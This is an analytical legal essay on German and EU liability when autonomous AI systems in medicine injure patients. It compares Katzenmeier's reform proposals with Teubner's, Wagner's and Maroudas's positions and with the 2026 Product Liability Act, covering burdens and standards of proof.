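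Teubner finds this unjust. Katzenmeier quotes him as calling the principle "merciless" and reports the criticism that treating digital risks as part of the general risks of life is fundamentally unjust. The 2023 chapter adds Teubner's argument that a society that lets machines make decisions must also ensure that someone is effectively responsible for them. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Beckers and Teubner write that nobody is liable under current law if everyone involved took care. They propose that whoever uses an autonomous software agent should answer for its actions as a principal.

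Katzenmeier also cites Mühlböck and Taupitz for the gap and contrasts their sober treatment with Teubner's biting criticism. As he presents them, they reject the analogy to § 278 for the usual doctrinal reasons and expect exculpation under § 831 to succeed. Their case for a gap therefore rests on the ordinary rules of liability and does not depend on Teubner's theory of digital legal subjects.

The size of the gap depends partly on how often AI will injure patients even though everyone took care, and how often somebody will have made a mistake that nobody can trace. Katzenmeier infers from the rules that claims will regularly fail. He cites no judgment in which a patient lost because a system was autonomous, and such cases should be rare while humans still carry out almost all AI decisions in medicine.

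Vasileios Maroudas (2024), in *Fault–Based Liability for Medical Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects untraceable mistakes to be the main problem for now. He argues that self-learning systems are generally presumed to be safer than older technology, so their autonomy obscures the cause of harm more than it increases the danger. People can still make mistakes when they build, train, maintain or use a system, and its opacity hides them. Existing law covers these mistakes in theory, but the patient cannot prove them. Maroudas therefore attributes the problem to the burden of proof rather than the fault principle.

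He supports this by comparing German with Greek law. Both require fault, measure negligence objectively and presume fault in contract, though this presumption helps patients little in either country. Greece, however, has a special rule in Article 8 of its consumer protection law, Law 2251/1994, which follows a 1990 EU proposal that was later abandoned. Maroudas reads Article 8 as requiring the doctor to prove either that there was no treatment error or that the error did not cause the harm.

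In the haemorrhage case with the lost log, a Greek hospital would therefore probably lose, while a German patient would normally have to prove both error and causation. The Greek rule helps patients whose doctors may have been careless, but a hospital that could prove it had done everything right would still win. German courts could not simply adopt this rule. Maroudas himself agrees that German law would not permit a general presumption of error, because doctors cannot fully control how a patient's body reacts.

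The comparison also shows that Katzenmeier's criticism of the word "gap" applies only to accidents, which are what the rule *casum sentit dominus* covers. If a technician forgot an update, or the manufacturer trained the system on incomplete data, the injury may not be an accident, and the law may already contain a reason to shift the loss. The patient then loses only because she cannot prove what happened. It is fair to call that a gap, and better records or a different burden of proof could narrow it.

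If everyone took care and the product was not defective, the disagreement is about the purpose of liability law, and further evidence cannot resolve it. Katzenmeier's approach treats the machine's mistake much like an unavoidable complication of surgery, for which the patient has no claim either, whereas Teubner treats it like a mistake by a member of staff. Teubner's comparison is more convincing when a hospital has replaced a person with a machine and the machine misses what a competent person would have seen, because the patient then loses a claim she would have had. If no competent person would have seen it, treating the machine like a member of staff gives her no claim, and compensating her would require another reason.

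## Katzenmeier's reform proposals and the law of December 2026

Katzenmeier rejects the word "gap" but wants the law to change. In his 2024 chapter, he proposes keeping manufacturers liable without fault, but only for defective products. He would reverse the burden of proof for the defect, so that the manufacturer has to show that its system had none, and he would ease the proof of causation. For users, he would abolish exculpation under § 831 BGB, which lets an employer escape liability for an assistant by proving that it took due care itself.

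Katzenmeier proposes making causation easier to prove when systems are networked. A patient has no influence on how a hospital connects its software, so he finds it unconvincing that she should lose her case because nobody can trace a failure through the network. He and Tobias Voigt have argued that courts could already borrow a presumption of causation from the German Medicines Act.

Reversing the burden of proof for the defect was harder because Article 4 of the 1985 EU directive on product liability required the injured person to prove the defect, and Germany could not depart from it. Producer liability under § 823(1) BGB left more room for a reversal, because the BGH had already made manufacturers disprove their fault. Katzenmeier urged the courts to do the same for defects in digital products if the legislature did not act. The 2022 German Jurists' Conference adopted a resolution to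 the same effect.

### The doctor who did nothing wrong

A hospital may install every update and follow every instruction, and its system may still miss a brain haemorrhage. If a court applies § 831 by analogy today, the hospital pays nothing because it can prove its care. Without that defence, it would have to pay for the system's unlawful conduct even though none of its staff had made a mistake. The same would apply to a doctor who used such a system in their own practice, but probably not to a radiologist employed by the hospital, because the hospital deploys the system.

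Katzenmeier writes that the law would presume that the user selected or supervised the machine carelessly, and that the user could no longer rebut this presumption. The user would then be liable regardless of fault, which is hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same conclusion, that users are liable for their own errors. The rule would also make the hospital liable to the patient in tort for the machine's conduct, although he declines to attribute that conduct to the hospital in contract under § 278 BGB.

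He could answer that this is still liability for a wrong, since the system must have acted unlawfully. How much that protects a careful doctor depends on what "unlawfully" means for a machine, which he does not define. If the system is held to the standard of a competent human, the hospital is liable when it misses a bleed that a radiologist would have seen, but not when it misses a pattern nobody would have recognised. If every injury the system causes counts as unlawful, the hospital is liable in both cases, and the reform comes close to the strict liability he rejects. The human standard fits the rest of his programme better.

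He considers the defence misguided for human assistants as well as for machines. Human assistants, he notes, are at least liable themselves, while a machine has no assets to pay damages with.

There are also practical reasons for making the user pay. The user benefits from the system, decides when and how to use it, and is easier to identify than the maker of a faulty component. Katzenmeier compares this with road accidents, where the victim claims from the keeper of the car and the keeper's insurer may then recover the money from the manufacturer. He also reports Gerhard Wagner's objection that this detour takes more work and costs more to administer. Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University in Berlin, wants liability to rest with whoever controls the system, and the manufacturer can change it through updates for as long as it is in use. Gerald Spindler doubted that control is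 so concentrated, since developers, data suppliers and network operators all influence the result. Katzenmeier wants to weigh control, benefit and attributability together, but he does not say how much each should count.

### Strict liability and compensation funds

Under strict liability, the patient would have to prove only that the special danger of a digital system had materialised and injured her, not that the system was defective. As Katzenmeier presents Wagner's argument, this would solve every problem of proving a defect at once. Herbert Zech also favours strict liability, and so did the 2022 Jurists' Conference.

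Katzenmeier argues that the Product Liability Act does not make manufacturers strictly liable, although most German lawyers say it does. In his view, the Act makes them liable for marketing a defective product, which is objectively wrongful, and not for marketing a product as such. He has three reasons for going no further.

Katzenmeier's first objection to strict liability for manufacturers is that the EU's product liability directive harmonises the law fully, so only the EU could introduce it. That is an obstacle for the German legislature, but it does not show that the idea is bad. He also fears that manufacturers would innovate less if they had to pay even when they had acted lawfully. He gives no figures for this, and a manufacturer that knows its system's error rate could insure against the claims and include the premium in its price.

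The third reason, which Katzenmeier takes from Teubner, is doctrinal. Strict liability suits objects that are dangerous in themselves, whereas the risk of an autonomous system is that it makes a wrong decision. This is a good argument for treating the system like an assistant, as Katzenmeier does under § 831, but it is less clear why it should spare the manufacturer strict liability. A patient with an untreated haemorrhage has suffered the same injury whether the computer broke down or decided wrongly.

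In practice, his proposal might come close to Wagner's. If nobody can explain why a neural network missed a bleed, the manufacturer may find it as hard to prove there was no defect as the patient now finds it to prove there was one. The two approaches would then differ mainly where the manufacturer has good test data. If it can show that the system was as safe as anyone could expect, even though it erred, the manufacturer would owe the patient nothing under Katzenmeier's rule but would have to compensate her under strict liability.

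Compensation could also come from outside liability law. Zech considers whether, as systems become more closely networked, a collective scheme modelled on Germany's statutory accident insurance should replace individual liability. Others would keep liability and add a compensation fund. The patient would have a claim that did not depend on anyone's liability, and would not need to prove which company or doctor had caused the injury.

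Katzenmeier sees the attraction of insurance for treatment risks, which he has written about since his 2002 book, but he thinks it is difficult to define which injuries it should cover. A woman who arrives with a haemorrhage may suffer brain damage even after perfect treatment, so a fund for AI injuries would still have to separate harm caused by the AI from harm caused by the illness. He also expects anonymous schemes to dilute responsibility and weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Above all, nobody has settled who would finance them.

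### The new Product Liability Act

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive, and Germany had to transpose it by 9 December 2026. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the act modernising product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and adopted it that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The act applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

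The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill of February 2026, sets out the detailed rules. The final wording may differ in places because the legal affairs committee made a recommendation before the vote, but Nicolas describes the same main features. Germany had little freedom because the new directive also harmonises the law fully.

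Manufacturers remain liable without fault, but only for defects, as Katzenmeier wanted. He also wanted software to count as a product, and § 2 of the bill treats it as one whether it runs on a hospital's own computer or in the cloud. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a slide deck by the German medical technology association BVMed, lists AI systems among the examples of software. Only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt.

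Mere information is still not a product. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the legal affairs committee, Wagner (2026) concludes that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice falls outside the act even if it makes someone ill. A manufacturer of diagnostic software might therefore argue that "no bleeding detected" is only information, but this argument should fail for a haemorrhage detector. Under § 7 of the bill, courts must consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent harm has failed to do so, as a detector does when it overlooks bleeding. The outcome is less certain for a general chatbot that a doctor consults about a scan.

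When assessing a defect, courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A system is not defective merely because a better one exists. The bill does not resolve Katzenmeier's question of whether to compare an autonomous system with a careful human or with other systems.

Katzenmeier had criticised the old Act for judging a product by its condition when it came onto the market, although manufacturers can alter software afterwards. § 8 of the bill moves the decisive moment to when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer retains control as long as it can supply updates. It therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the defect arose later if the cause was its software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, a manufacturer can be liable if its detector gradually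 misses more bleeds because hospitals have bought new scanners, and it could have corrected this but did not.

The development-risk defence remains in § 9, but the date for judging whether anyone could have detected the defect also moves later for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. The defence may therefore protect the manufacturer against a claim by the first patient whose rare pattern of bleeding the system misses, but fail against a later patient's claim once the weakness has become detectable.

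Wagner supports keeping the defence. He knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully, and the BGH never allowed it for manufacturing defects. Under the directive, Germany could remove the defence only for particular categories of product and on grounds of public interest. The cases from those 40 years mostly predate learning systems, so they are weak evidence of how often such systems will fail in ways nobody could have detected.

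Hospitals can become manufacturers under the bill. Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then puts it into operation is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own scans could therefore count as a manufacturer, and one that develops and uses its own system probably would. A hospital that counts as a manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that it was not at fault.

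§ 23 keeps the old Act in force for products that came onto the market or into service by 8 December 2026. Most of the AI that hospitals now use will stay under the old rules, including the patient's burden of proving the defect. The transitional rule does not address updates in which a manufacturer replaces the whole model in an old system, so courts will have to decide whether such an update creates a new product.

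### Why a presumption is not a reversal

Katzenmeier wanted the manufacturer to bear the burden of proof for the defect in every case involving an autonomous system. The new law leaves that burden with the patient and helps her under certain conditions.

She can first ask the court to order disclosure under § 19 of the bill, provided she has already sued and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The Bundesregierung expects about 1,000 such applications a year and estimates that each will take companies 40 minutes of work, which seems too low if a patient asks for the test results and training data of a neural network.

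Under § 20(1), the court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The defendant ignores the disclosure order.
- The patient proves that the product violated a binding safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She proves that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

The third presumption is of little use in the case that concerns Katzenmeier most, where an AI system examines a scan and misses a small bleed. Even a good system sometimes errs, so the miss may not be an obvious malfunction, as a crash that left the scan unread would be.

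If the defect is established, § 20(2) presumes causation where the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. § 20(3) applies when, despite disclosure, a patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, causation or both, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. She then only has to prove that what she asserts is likely.

This last rule lowers the standard of proof without reversing the burden. If "likely" means more likely than not, and the court concludes from the expert evidence that a defect is 40 per cent likely, the patient loses. Under Katzenmeier's reversal she would win on the defect, because the manufacturer has not proved that there was none. At 60 per cent she could win under either rule, but § 20(3) requires her to show first that ordinary proof was excessively difficult. In his chapter, Katzenmeier describes the Commission's 2022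 draft of the directive as easing proof and modifying its standard "instead of" reversing the burden.

Katzenmeier had asked the courts to go further under § 823(1) BGB only if the legislature did nothing. Fault-based claims remain available after the reform, so a court could still reverse the burden of proof for defects in those claims, but his argument for doing so is weaker now that the legislature has acted.

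The new act changes little for claims against hospitals. Its disclosure rule applies only to product liability claims and only between the parties to the lawsuit, so a patient who sues the manufacturer alone cannot use it to obtain the hospital's technical log. Wagner calls it absurd that German law grants access to evidence in patent and cartel cases but not to many people with severe injuries, and he wants a general right of access to evidence in all civil cases.

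A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have introduced access to evidence and presumptions of causation into national tort law, which might have helped patients. Katzenmeier observed that it contained no new basis of liability. Wagner reports that the EU has since abandoned the proposal, and he agrees with that decision. Patients suing a hospital over an AI error therefore still depend on the general German rules of proof.

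### The proposal to lower the standard of proof for patients

The Bundestag held a hearing on those rules on 25 March 2026. The Green parliamentary group had called for a reform of patients' rights, and Katzenmeier (2026) submitted a statement to the health committee on the group's central demand, a lower standard of proof for causation. The statement does not discuss AI, but its argument applies to every patient who claims against a hospital, including those injured by an AI error.

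The wording he examines comes from a 2021 position paper of the AOK-Bundesverband, an association of public health insurers. The proposal would add a sixth paragraph to § 630h BGB. Its first sentence would require the patient to prove the treatment error and the injury. The second would let her prove the causal link between them by showing that it was more likely than not.

According to Katzenmeier, supporters of the lower standard of proof believe that courts make fewer mistakes if they follow the more probable account in doubtful cases. They also think a judgment that openly weighs probabilities is easier to follow and review than one based on a judge's personal conviction. They consider it fairer to decide for the more probable account than to rule against it because of the burden of proof.

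Katzenmeier objects first to the drafting. The first sentence repeats the general rule and makes it unclear whether the presumption for fully controllable risks would still apply. The second fits badly with the presumptions for unqualified staff and gross errors, which do not require causation to be probable.

He then argues that the reform would lead to proportional liability. If a probability just above 50 per cent is enough, it seems wrong to make the doctor pay for the whole loss, so to be consistent, courts would have to divide the damages according to the probability. Wagner has advocated such a division, but Katzenmeier thinks it would serve nobody. A doctor who only possibly caused the harm has a legitimate interest in paying nothing, and a patient who has proved her case has a legitimate interest in full compensation. Since some doubt almost always remains, she would nearly always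 lose part of that compensation.

His practical objection is false precision. Experts can usually give only rough probabilities, and combining several estimates hides how uncertain they are. Yet the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent would decide the whole case. He also warns of rising insurance premiums in fields such as obstetrics. Most fundamentally, he believes the reform would turn liability for wrongful harm into compensation for exposure to risk, which he regards as a task for social insurance.

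The warning about percentages is sound, but every threshold produces a jump. Under present law, a patient who almost convinces the court gets nothing, the same as a patient with no evidence. The objection about compensating mere risk would also count against reversing the burden of proof after gross errors, which Katzenmeier accepts. In the 2004 case of the missed pelvic fracture, the clinic bore the burden of proof although its error had probably made no difference to the healing. A doctor whose ordinary error probably did cause the injury seems to have less reason to complain than that clinic. Katzenmeier's better argument is that a reversal needs a special justification, whereas the proposed paragraph would apply to every treatment error.

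### Can he favour easier proof against manufacturers?

In 2024 Katzenmeier called for making causation easier to prove in claims against manufacturers, and in 2026 he opposed doing the same for claims against doctors. He does not discuss how the two positions relate.

Katzenmeier's theory of proof offers a way to reconcile them. He wants the parties' duties and control to determine who bears the risk that something cannot be proved. A manufacturer designs the AI system and may know how it interacts with other systems, while the patient has no influence on its design or its interactions. In ordinary treatment, much of the uncertainty comes from the patient's own body and illness, which the doctor cannot fully control. On this view, the law may treat manufacturers and doctors differently.

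The reconciliation works for a presumption tied to a typical risk, such as § 20(2) of the new act. It works less well for § 20(3), which accepts mere likelihood. His 2024 chapter cites the corresponding article of the Commission's draft in support of easing proof of causation, although he describes that article as modifying the standard of proof. If probabilities are too imprecise to decide a claim against a doctor, they are also too imprecise to decide one against a software company, which likewise has to pay the whole loss. His objections about false precision and the jump at 50 per cent therefore apply to both claims, and only his argument from control can justify the distinction.

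The difference could decide the haemorrhage case. Suppose the hospital had carelessly skipped an update, the system was also defective, and the court thinks it 70 per cent likely that prompt treatment would have prevented the brain damage. The patient loses against the hospital unless its error was gross, because 70 per cent is not full proof. She might win against the manufacturer on the same evidence if the system came onto the market after 8 December 2026 and the court accepts that the medical uncertainty makes proof excessively difficult. Under § 14 of the bill, the hospital's contribution to the damage would not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.
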